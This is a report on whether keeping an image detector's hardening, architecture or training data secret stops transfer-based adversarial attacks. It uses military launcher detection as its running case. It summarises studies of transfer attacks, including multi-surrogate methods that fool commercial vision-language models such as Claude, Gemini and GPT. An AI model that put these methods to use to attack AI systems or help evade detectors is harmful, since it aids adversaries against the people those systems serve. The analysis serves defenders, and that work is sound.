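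Hiding how strong the defence is can achieve more. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues imagine a police station that has two patrols on some days and one on others. It guards two valuable districts, where an unopposed attack does 12 units of damage, and a poorer one, where it does 2. On a day with two patrols, the station loses 1.5 units on average if it shows both. If it hides one, the attacker thinks it may face a single patrol and attacks a valuable district. The station loses nothing, because the two patrols are guarding both valuable districts.

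Guo and colleagues then change one number, so that the police gain 8 units by catching an attacker in the poorer district. The police now gain 0.5 units on average by showing both patrols, which draws the attacker to that district, but still gain nothing by hiding one. The researchers prove that this kind of secrecy does at least as well as openness in zero-sum games, but it can do worse in other games, as it does in this example. Hiding and finding a launcher is close to zero-sum, but checking an arms-control treaty may not be, because an agency that shows it can count launchers may persuade the other side not to build extra ones.

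### The value of hiding one fact about a classifier

Fenaux and colleagues measured what an attacker gains by knowing whether a classifier is hardened, meaning trained or equipped to resist adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer attacks using 181 models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The models classified images from either CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten categories, or ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in a thousand. Attackers generally did better when the surrogate and target were both hardened or both unhardened.

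One of the nine attacks, VNI-FGSM, refines the step-by-step method described earlier. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that the targets misclassified under this attack, which is 100 minus their adversarial accuracy. A higher percentage means the attack was more successful.

| | Unhardened target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

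If the attacker knows which model the defender chose, it picks the matching surrogate. The defender's best choice is then a hardened model, which gets 36.41% of the photographs wrong.

If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better. An attacker who expects a hardened target will use a hardened surrogate, and against that surrogate an unhardened target makes only 34.84% errors. But a defender who always took advantage of this would soon face unhardened surrogates and 58.16% errors. It has to choose at random, using an unhardened model with some probability q that leaves the attacker no better off with one surrogate than with the other:

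58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

The solution is q = 0.215, meaning the defender uses an unhardened model about 22% of the time. The attacker then gets 36.07 from either surrogate and, in the solution, uses a hardened one about 95% of the time. This is an equilibrium because neither side can improve its result by changing only its own strategy.

The defender reduces errors from 36.41% to 36.07%, or by about one photograph in 300, by hiding its choice of model. The reduction is small because it comes only from the times the defender uses an unhardened model. Against a hardened surrogate, that model makes 1.57 points fewer errors, but the defender can risk using it only 21.5% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the reduction of 0.34 points.

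Even this small gain has little to do with resisting attack. With no attack at all, the unhardened models got 24.22% of the photographs wrong and the hardened ones 28.34%, because hardening usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. With these ordinary errors subtracted, attacks made with a hardened surrogate added 10.62 points of error to unhardened targets and 8.07 to hardened ones. A defender that counted only the errors caused by the attack would always choose a hardened model and would gain nothing by hiding that choice.

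The other attacks gave similar results. Fenaux and colleagues compared the secret and known versions of the game for all nine attacks on both sets of pictures. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose which attack to use, secrecy helped the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who guesses wrong about whether the target is hardened, however, can lose far more than one point. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM made unhardened targets fail on 85.55% of pictures when the surrogate was also unhardened, but on only 29.82% when it was hardened. Against hardened targets, switching to a hardened surrogate raised the errors added by the attack from 3.40 points to 17.19. Secrecy doesn't let the defender benefit from these gaps, because the attacker can infer that a sensible defender will usually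 harden its model. The defender would benefit more from a careless adversary. Many published tests use only unhardened surrogates, and an adversary that copied them would often be using the wrong kind.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* confirms that a mismatch can stop most attacks, at least when the attacker may change the image only slightly. Its tests used a hardened and an unhardened version of the ResNet-50 classifier. When each pixel could change by at most 4/255, none of seven attacks designed on the unhardened version fooled the hardened one more than 2.2% of the time. The most successful attack designed on the hardened version fooled the unhardened one 6.4% of the time.

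With a limit of 16/255, a simple attack designed on a different hardened classifier fooled four unhardened ones 78.5% of the time on average. The researchers suspect that changes this large succeed partly by degrading the image rather than by exploiting a weakness the models share. A disguise that works this way is still useful to an army, which can also paint patterns much bolder than either limit allows. A mismatch in hardening may therefore protect a real detector less than the results at 4/255 suggest.

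In the tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the defender hid one yes-or-no fact about its model. The attacker could guess it, because one of the two answers was usually much better for the defender. The attacker also had public models that did the same task as the target, usually with the same training photographs and labels, so the tests did not measure the value of hiding everything else about a model.

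An agency would be harder to predict if it picked at random from several equally accurate detectors. Suppose a disguise works 60% of the time against the detector it was made for and 20% against any other. An army that knows which detector is in use succeeds 60% of the time. If it has to guess, it succeeds 40% of the time with two detectors and 30% with four. In the earlier example with C = 1, where the break-even rate was 0.40, four detectors would be enough to deter the army. That benefit disappears if one disguise works equally well against all four. The value of secrecy therefore depends on whether an agency can build good detectors that differ enough for a disguise made for one to fail against the others.

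## Does an unfamiliar architecture stop attacks from transferring?

An agency could protect its launcher detector just by giving it an unusual architecture, or arrangement of layers, if disguises made for one architecture usually failed against others. Whether this would work depends on why disguises transfer between models.

### Why attacks transfer

An attacker decides how to alter each pixel by computing the surrogate's gradient, which measures how fast the surrogate's loss (its distance from the correct answer) rises as each pixel gets lighter. The attack transfers if the same alteration also raises the target's loss far enough. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) worked out what determines whether an attack transfers.

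Let ℓ be the target's loss and *g* its gradient at the image *x*. For a small alteration δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g.

The attacker cannot see *g*, so it moves as far as the limit ε allows in the direction of the surrogate's gradient ĝ. Here ε limits the overall length of the alteration and not, as before, the change in each pixel. The target's loss then rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length ‖g‖ measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the image. The cosine measures how well the two models are aligned. It is 1 if their gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

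Suppose an image has only two pixels, the target's gradient is (3, 4), and the detector misses the launcher once its loss has risen by 3.

| Gradient that the attacker follows | cos θ | Rise in the target's loss, ε = 1 | Rise, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own, (3, 4) | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| A well-aligned surrogate's, (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| A nearly perpendicular surrogate's, (1.5, −0.8) | 0.15 | 0.76 | 3.1 |

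With a limit of 1, the well-aligned surrogate is almost as useful as the target itself, and the poorly aligned one is useless. With a limit of 4, even the poorly aligned surrogate is just good enough. The approximation becomes less reliable for large alterations, but it explains why a mismatch between models protects less when the attacker can change more, as an army can by painting a whole vehicle.

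A third factor, from Demontis and colleagues, is how much the surrogate's loss varies when someone retrains it on different images of the same kind. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may exploit a quirk of one training run that the target doesn't share. Simpler surrogates tend to vary less, so attacks built on them often transfer better.

To test this, the researchers attacked classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, using surrogates trained on different images from those used to train the targets. Alignment correlated strongly (0.91) with how much of an attack's strength carried over to another model. The correlation was weaker (0.69) for detectors of malicious Android apps. The targets' average error also rose sharply with the size of the alteration allowed. Depending on the surrogate, it was between 12% and 23% with a limit of 1, and between 64% and 96% with a limit of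 5.

Architecture predicted alignment poorly. Two linear classifiers of the same design, trained on different images with little pressure to stay simple, had a cosine of only 0.14. But when training strongly favoured simple solutions, a linear classifier and a small neural network had a cosine of 0.79, almost the same as two such networks (0.80). With a limit of 2, attacks designed on the linear classifier made the network wrong 59% of the time, compared with 58% for attacks designed on a second network. The models were tiny and the task was easy, but the results show that a surrogate can work even when its architecture is quite different from its target's.

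Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a mathematical reason. Suppose one network turns an image into features φ(x) and scores them with weights *w*. A second network can scramble the features with an invertible matrix Q and unscramble them when it computes the score:

w · φ(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)).

The two networks have different internal values but give the same answer to every image, so any altered image that fools one also fools the other. An attack that altered the features directly would usually fail to transfer. But an army can only alter what the camera records, so an unfamiliar architecture protects the agency only if it makes the detector respond differently to images.

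### Two experiments that disagree

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked a small convolutional network, a kind that combines information from patches of neighbouring pixels to analyse an image. The network correctly classified 73% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories.

| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
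|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Knowing the architecture let the attacker lower the model's accuracy by a further 6 percentage points if it also had the training data, and by a further 3 if it didn't. Both gains are small compared with the 55 points an attacker could take away without knowing either. Random guessing would be 10% accurate, and Zhang and colleagues judged both 8% and 18% accuracy low enough to disrupt operations. They cautioned that other models could give different results and recommended that the US Defense Department repeat the test on the models it uses.

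In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 12,960 tests. They trained 72 classifiers to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. The classifiers covered three well-known convolutional architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11), pictures from two search engines, and four balances between the categories. Attacks did much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and the researchers called them "almost unsuccessful" when the architectures differed. Of the seven attacks they calculated on surrogates, the only one designed for transfer did best.

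Differences between the models probably explain part of the disagreement. RAND's attacker "did not know" the architecture in the sense that its own model had 32 hidden layers and the target had 64. Models this similar are likely to be well aligned. AlexNet, ResNet and VGG differ from one another much more.

The tasks also differed. An attack on a ten-category classifier succeeds if the classifier assigns the image to any of nine wrong categories, while a two-category classifier has only one wrong category. RAND's target also made many mistakes before anyone attacked it. Alecci and colleagues found that attacks transferred best on the men-and-women task, where their classifiers were least accurate, and poorly on bikes and motorbikes, where they were almost perfect.

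Zhang and colleagues used a single-step attack, which leaves little opportunity to fit the alteration to one surrogate. Alecci and colleagues set the strength of each attack by how well it fooled the surrogate, within a limit on how much it degraded the image. An attack tuned this way may be too weak to fool a different model.

Hiding a launcher from an agency's detector is like a two-way task, because the army succeeds only if the detector draws no box. But detectors of small objects in satellite images are far from perfect, and Alecci and colleagues' results suggest that this makes them easier to attack.

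### Convolutional networks and transformers

Many newer image models are transformers, which cut an image into tiles and relate each tile to all the others. Switching from a convolutional network to a transformer is a bigger change than either experiment above tested, and it stops many attacks designed on a convolutional surrogate. In *NAT* (2025), an attack designed on one convolutional surrogate fooled 16 convolutional networks 84% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25% of the time. It fooled the transformers 54% of the time when given 40 tries per image, which an army does not get. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack designed on four surrogates together succeeded about 78% of the time against two convolutional networks and 30% to 34% of the time against two transformers.

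An unfamiliar architecture gives more protection in one direction than in the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks transfer much less well from a convolutional network to a transformer than from a transformer to a convolutional network. An attacker who doesn't know which type the target is should therefore include a transformer among the surrogates. This would work very well if the target were also a transformer. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found success rates of 91% to 93% between transformers, compared with 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. A hardened surrogate would also help, since *Defense That Attacks* found that such surrogates produced stronger attacks both within and across the two families.

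Tests on satellite images are closer to intelligence work, and their results also conflict. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that compare two images of one place and mark what has changed. No attack scored above 27% when the researchers moved it to a different model, and the highest score was between two models with the same type of backbone. These results may overstate how well an unusual design protects a change detector, because the researchers used a standard attack on one surrogate at a time, which is the easiest kind of transfer attack to resist.

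*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) reports higher success rates for patterns that look like cloud. Average success exceeded 45% against three of the architectures and reached 79% against AlexNet on one dataset. These models label a whole scene, such as a harbour or a farm, and a cloud can cover much of it. The comparison suggests that attacks using large, natural-looking changes depend less on the target's architecture than attacks using faint noise, although an army can't control where clouds form.

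### Using many surrogates at once

An attacker who cannot identify the architecture can design one alteration to fool many surrogates together. If it wants the target to give a particular wrong label *y*, it looks for the altered image *x′* that minimises the average loss over T surrogates:

(1/T) Σ L(fᵢ(x′), y), while ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Averaging the surrogates' gradients tends to cancel what is peculiar to one surrogate and keep what they have in common, which an unseen target probably shares. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that plain averaging can cancel too much, so the attack stops improving as surrogates are added. They avoided this with methods that search for a direction in which the surrogates agree.

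They used up to 64 public classifiers as surrogates and attacked seven targets with architectures outside that set. The success rate followed the formula

success rate = α log T + C,

where α and C are constants that depend on the target and the wrong label. Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from one surrogate to 64 adds 30, but the next 5 points require another 64 models. An adversary can download public models, so its main costs are computing time and the work of getting them all to run. The gains from adding surrogates shrink, but several dozen of them are affordable for a state.

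Liu and colleagues then attacked commercial vision-language models, which take a picture and answer questions about it in text. Their surrogates were 12 versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions. They counted an attack as a success when the target model's description mentioned the object the attack was meant to make it report. The table shows their results averaged over five such objects.

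| Target | Limit of 8/255 | Limit of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |

As they added surrogates, the alterations looked more and more like the object itself. They also note that with a limit of 16/255 or more, the task starts to become drawing the object. Part of the improvement in the right-hand column therefore comes from adding something to the picture that any competent model would recognise.

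### Closed commercial models in 2026

The models in that table are now old, but attacks also transfer to newer ones. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five open surrogate models to make one photograph pass for another. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 pairs of photographs on each of five commercial models whose architectures are secret. The attack succeeded 81% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 76% on Claude Opus 5, and between 56% and 61% on three versions of GPT-5.6.

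The attack tries to match the second photograph both as a whole and in its local details. It also repeatedly changes the brightness and colour balance while designing the alteration, so that the result does not depend on how one surrogate model processes images. Both steps raised the success rate in a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models. The full attack succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 69% without the matching of local details and 68% without the changes in brightness and colour.

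Jia and colleagues also ran older attacks against those six models, on the full set of photographs. An attack called COA succeeded 0.1% of the time and the new one 75%, with the same surrogates, pixel limit and number of rounds. An agency that had tested a secret model only with COA would have thought its architecture protected it almost perfectly. Failed transfer attacks are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better attack may succeed without any more knowledge of the target.

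Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), by contrast, small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models.

Some attacks on these systems still transfer badly. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the poor results of direct transfer to commercial models to the large gap between surrogate and target, which it narrows by using several surrogates and varied inputs. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), researchers tried several methods of making images on a single open model to control a vision-language model's replies, but the images had little effect on other models. Attacks that control the reply may be harder to transfer than attacks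 that change what the model appears to see, but an adversary needs only the second kind to hide or fake a launcher.

All of these attackers edited image files rather than physical objects, and Jia and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to judge whether two descriptions matched. In their smaller test, six ordinary ways of cleaning up the image before the model saw it cut the attack's success rate from 86% to between 59% and 80%. An attack that had to survive printing, distance and weather would succeed even less often. But these reductions would also apply to an attack on a public model, so they are weak evidence that a secret architecture helps.

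### Do different large models make the same mistakes?

One reason attacks might transfer so well is that large models are becoming alike. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", models trained in different ways come to represent the world similarly as they improve. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that if this is right, adversarial examples should transfer more easily. The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models looked clearly more alike on one measure, but the trend was very weak on another.

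Models can be compared by their mistakes, without looking inside them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 language models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choices would have matched 13% of the time. Sharing a basic architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often, even when their architectures and companies differed. Architecture therefore accounted for only a small part of what the models had in common.

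Some of that agreement arises because any model is prone to certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged about 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing differed most. A buyer can therefore find pairs that fail together less often.

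Developers' names don't reliably indicate which pairs those are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that choosing models from different families did not consistently make their errors more independent.

The task also matters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, a task fairly close to what intelligence analysts do. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0.74 between Claude and Gemini), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used a different set of 62 tasks, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's deviations was only 0.12.

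Two models that make the same mistakes on ordinary questions won't necessarily be fooled by the same disguise. Two detectors might both miss launchers in deep shadow but react differently to a painted pattern. Direct tests on closed commercial models are better evidence of whether attacks transfer, and they show that keeping the architecture secret often doesn't stop a capable attacker.

An unfamiliar architecture still helps against an adversary that has few surrogates or uses an old attack. In the earlier example where preparation cost 1 unit, the army needed a 40% success rate to break even. If it had only a convolutional surrogate, faced a transformer and did no better than the 25% in *NAT*, it would not attempt the deception. Spending another unit on a set of varied surrogates would raise its break-even rate to 47%, but it would go ahead if it could match the 67% that Jia and colleagues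 averaged on the five newest commercial models. None of these success rates comes from hiding launchers, but the example shows how an extra unit of preparation can undo the protection of an unfamiliar design.

An agency could get better protection from an architecture that responds to images differently from every public model, but it would have to test for that difference with strong attacks. The training data may limit how differently the model can respond. All the surrogates and targets in Liu and colleagues' main experiment were trained on ImageNet, so they learned to recognise the same things from the same photographs. An adversary facing a detector trained on classified images would have to guess the data as well as the architecture.

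## Does private training data protect a model?

An agency that trains its launcher detector on classified images can hide several things from an adversary:

- The examples. The adversary doesn't know which images the detector learned from, although it may have similar ones.
- The class list. The adversary doesn't know which categories the detector distinguishes, or whether "mobile launcher" is one of them.
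- The sensor. The images may come from a satellite that records details or wavelengths the adversary cannot record itself.

Most published tests hide none of these from the attacker, so their success rates probably overstate how often an attack would work against an agency with private data. A few studies have tried to measure by how much.

### When the two sides share only some of their data

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker in much the same position as an adversary of an intelligence service. The attacker cannot query the target or see how it reacts. It gets only one chance, because a failed attack would alert the defender, and it needs a minimum success rate, much like the break-even rate, to make the attempt worthwhile.

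Richards and colleagues divided public image collections between a surrogate and a target with the same architecture. Each model learned half of the classes in a collection, such as 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures. The researchers varied how many classes the two models had in common and, within those common classes, how many of the training images were the same, from none to all in steps of 25%. They trained a new surrogate and target for each of the 25 combinations, and repeated the experiment five times with different random choices. They then altered test images to fool the surrogate and measured how much accuracy the target lost on the classes that both models knew.

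The table shows how strongly the attack's success correlated with each kind of sharing. A positive number means attacks tended to do better when the models shared more.

| Image collection | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes, larger photographs) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
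| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | −0.43 | 0.66 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, attacks usually did worse when the target's training images were private. On CIFAR-10, they did better when the models shared no training images than when they shared all of them. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this. The CIFAR-10 models learned only five classes each, so the result may not mean much for larger systems, but it shows that an agency can't assume private images will help. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect.

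Success was also hard to predict. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more between repeats when the models shared few classes. This variation matters to an attacker with only one chance. Suppose an army will go ahead only if it is nearly certain that its chance of success is at least 40%. It would go ahead if rehearsals on different pairs of models gave success rates between 50% and 60%, but not if the rates ranged from 25% to 85% with the same average. Private data can therefore deter a cautious army without lowering its average chance of success.

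Richards and colleagues then found a way for the attacker to remove much of this uncertainty. An ordinary attack pushes an image towards whichever wrong answer is easiest to reach. If the surrogate distinguishes the T-72 from the T-90, the easiest way to make it err may be to make one tank look like the other. That is useless against a detector with a single category for tanks. The new attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, calculates an alteration, and repeats this 100 times with different selections. It then averages the results:

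δ = (1/100) Σ δⱼ,

where δⱼ is the alteration calculated with the *j*th selection. The average can't depend much on any one class that the target may lack.

With this attack, the number of classes shared by the attacker's model and the target made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the proportion of images they shared. The attacker can therefore test the worst case with two models of its own that share few classes and no images. The result is a lower limit on how well the attack should do against the real target. The method needs about 100 times as much computation at each step, but a state has enough computing power for that.

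The lower limit holds only if the real target resembles the attacker's practice target. In these experiments, the "private" images were the other part of a public collection, and the two models always had the same architecture. Classified satellite images could differ much more from an adversary's own images.

### Finding substitute images

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, came closer to a real adversary's problem by collecting new training images. They downloaded about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google, and cleaned up the ones they needed by hand. They trained surrogates on up to 25 classes, including tanks, police vans and warplanes, and used them to attack standard classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates also trained on ImageNet.

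| Surrogates used together | Accuracy lost with the attacker's own images and about 25 classes | Accuracy lost with the target's images and all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks | 54 points | 58 points |
| Four networks, two of them VGG | 57 points | 68 points |
| Four networks, two of them ResNet | 58 points | 72 points |

Without the images and most of the class list, the attacker did 4 to 14 points worse. This is roughly in line with RAND's test, where knowing the training data helped by 2 to 5 points. But ImageNet's pictures also came from the web, so the attacker's substitutes were probably very similar to the originals.

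The reverse test is closer to an agency's situation, because the attacker used public ImageNet models and the target was trained on the new images. Targets with about 25 classes lost 27 points of accuracy when the attacker combined three surrogates and 58 or 59 when it combined four. An agency that had tested its detector against only the set of three would have badly underestimated the danger.

Targets with fewer classes lost less accuracy, on average 50 points with 25 classes, 38 with 14 and 31 with two. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that two-class models are more robust, but some of the difference comes from measuring the loss in points. A two-class model that guesses at random is still right about half the time, so it has less accuracy to lose. The two-class models started at about 92%, so a loss of 31 points would leave them at about 61%, not far above chance.

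Alecci and colleagues trained classifiers on images from either Bing or Google and found that the search engine usually mattered less to an attack's success than the architecture. Attacks still worked fairly well when the attacker and defender used different search engines, provided that their models had the same architecture.

The balance of classes in the training data had a clearer effect. Some of their classifiers were trained on four times as many pictures of women as of men. The best attack reliably made these classifiers mistake men for women, whatever the balance of the surrogate's training data, but rarely made them mistake women for men. A launcher detector is likely to have the same weakness, because an agency has far more pictures of trucks, tractors and empty forest than of launchers. If so, relying on a small secret collection of launcher pictures could make launchers easier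 to hide, and the agency might gain more from finding additional pictures than from guarding the ones it has.

### Guessing the class list

An attacker can also work without any of the target's images. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single public CLIP model, which matches pictures with words, and photographs of things the target had never learned to recognise. They calculated one pattern meant to make the target report an object of their choice, such as a hen, when the pattern was added to almost any picture. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32/255, twice the usual limit.

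The new attack made ImageNet classifiers give the chosen answer 70% of the time on average, without access to the target's training data. The best older attack in the comparison succeeded 67% of the time with a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset, but only 28% with CLIP as the surrogate. The older attacks alone would therefore have suggested that keeping training data private protects a model well.

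The attack does use the names of the target's classes, since it moves the picture towards the word "hen" and away from the other words on the list. Xu and colleagues also tested the attack without the exact list. The table gives the success rate against three families of ImageNet classifier.

| Class names the attacker used | ResNet | VGG | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true list | 78% | 66% | 63% |
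| The same classes in different words | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| The true list and 1,000 irrelevant classes | 77% | 65% | 63% |
| Only the class it wanted the target to report | 20% | 16% | 14% |

The attacker lost most of its success when it had no list. But a real attacker without the list would guess, and the middle rows suggest that it could include many guesses, because different wording and hundreds of wrong entries did little harm. Xu and colleagues did not test a list with many true classes missing, which is the mistake a real adversary is most likely to make. The names of trucks, tanks and launchers are hardly secret, though, so an army could probably list most of the classes a vehicle detector distinguishes. Secrecy would help more with categories that an outsider wouldn't think of, such as one for a particular kind of decoy.

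A surrogate model can help an attacker even if it lacks the relevant class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, divided ImageNet into groups such as "small vehicle" and "snake" and trained the surrogates and the targets on entirely different groups. When the surrogates were trained on small vehicles and the target on large ones, the researchers altered other pictures to resemble small vehicles. The target classified these as large vehicles 65% of the time and misclassified them in some way 76% of the time. In a harder test, the surrogates were trained on trains and boats but no road vehicles. Pictures altered to resemble trains were classified as large vehicles 45% of the time, compared with 6% for pictures altered to resemble boats. Even the boat pictures were misclassified in some way 48% of the time, and an army trying to hide something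 often needs only a misclassification.

These attacks worked by changing the features inside the surrogates. A standard attack on the surrogates' final answers resulted in a large-vehicle label only 6% of the time in the first test. The researchers also needed the target's labels for some ordinary pictures to learn which groups matched. An adversary of an intelligence service can't get those labels, but most of the matches were obvious enough to guess.

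### Hardening a model against unfamiliar data

An agency that combines private data with hardening may make its model less accurate under attack. When Richards and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training of their Mini-ImageNet models, the hardened targets generally did worse than the ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 points of accuracy. The loss grew as the attacker and target shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55) but was almost unrelated to how many images they shared (0.01). Richards and colleagues suspect that a hardened model learns to resist only the attacks that its own classes and data would produce.

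There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Hardening usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, so a hardened model can be less accurate under attack even if the attack reduces its accuracy by less. Richards and colleagues also hardened the surrogate along with the target, and hardened surrogates often produce stronger attacks. An army with an ordinary surrogate might not benefit in the same way.

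*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026), a more recent study from the French defence company Thales, also found that hardening can backfire. The researchers trained five detectors of faked faces on a public collection, FaceForensics++. With each detector as the surrogate, they ran three attacks on faces from that collection and another, Celeb-DF-V2, changing each pixel by up to 9/255. The table shows the percentage of altered images that the target got wrong.

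| Attack | Familiar faces, attacker has the target | Familiar faces, different architecture | New faces, attacker has the target | New faces, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, which takes several steps | 99.6 | 89.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| FGSM, which takes one step | 71.7 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| FPBA, made for detectors of faked images | 85.8 | 59.9 | 45.5 | 51.5 |

In the last two columns, only the faces under attack were new. All the surrogates and targets were trained on FaceForensics++, so the experiment does not show what happens when the target's training data is private. Serrano and colleagues nevertheless describe these columns as a mismatch between the attacker's and the defender's datasets, and conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data. The percentages also include images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack, and the detectors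 were already much less accurate on the new faces. Oddly, an attacker with access to the target itself did no better on those faces than one using a different architecture.

The results for hardened detectors are more useful to an agency, because its detector will also have to classify scenes unlike its training images. The most varied hardening used all three attacks and all five surrogates. With it, the average success rate of attacks from other architectures fell on familiar faces from 69% to 6%, but barely changed on new faces, going from 56% to 57%. Hardening with the one-step attack alone raised the success rate on new faces to 66%.

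Xu and colleagues had better results with hardening. Their attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time against ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, but only 15% to 30% of the time against 13 hardened ones, even though the attacker had used neither the target's images nor its architecture. Hardening can therefore work even when the attacker and defender use different data. An agency would have to test its hardened detector on attacks built from other people's data, and on images from places and seasons left out of its training set.

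### Sensors the adversary lacks

In all of these experiments, both sides used ordinary photographs. A secret sensor could make a bigger difference, because it changes what the army has to disguise.

When an army paints a panel as a disguise, the model receives only what the satellite's sensor records. A surrogate trained on colour photographs can help choose the paint, but colour has little effect on a radar image, which depends mainly on the vehicle's shape and materials. If the army knows about the radar, it can buy images from commercial radar satellites or fly a radar over its own launchers, then train a surrogate on the results. But it probably won't hide the heat of an engine under a net if it doesn't know that the agency can also detect heat.

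A second sensor also gives the agency another chance to notice the launcher. Suppose a disguise gets past a photograph detector 60% of the time and a separate heat detector 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the launcher only 18% of the time, well below the 40% that the army needed in the earlier example. The benefit shrinks if the army can design for both sensors at once. The patches for visible and infrared drone images described earlier often transferred, but their designers had both kinds of image.

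To get this protection, an agency needs a model trained to interpret the sensor's images, but the model doesn't have to be bespoke. A commercial model trained only on photographs probably can't interpret them, though further training on the agency's own images may be enough.

### How much classified images hide

The case for classified data is weaker if the adversary can take similar images itself. An army can photograph its own launcher as often as it likes, while the agency may have only a few hundred images from orbit. Xu and colleagues found that when CLIP did not know the word for a class, as few as four pictures of each class could replace the words and still give success rates above 90%.

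The agency knows more than the army about what else its detector has learned to recognise and how objects look in its own satellite images. The army can get some of this knowledge from public image collections. xView, which NGA helped to release in 2018, contains commercial satellite images with about a million labelled objects. MSTAR, from a US military research programme in the 1990s, contains radar images of the T-72 and other Soviet-designed vehicles. Neither is likely to show a new launcher, but the army can add its own images of one. It could then use the combined images to train a reasonable surrogate for the agency's detector.

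Such a surrogate might work well even though it shares no training images with the target. Two models trained to find vehicles will both need to respond to wheels, straight edges and shadows, and the tests by Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that related classes are often enough. In a further test, they trained the surrogates on ImageNet and the targets on Places365, a separate scene dataset, and the stronger attack still caused mistakes at least 75% of the time. But both datasets contain ordinary photographs. A classified archive may differ from xView in resolution, viewing angle and processing, and each difference could make the surrogate a poorer match.

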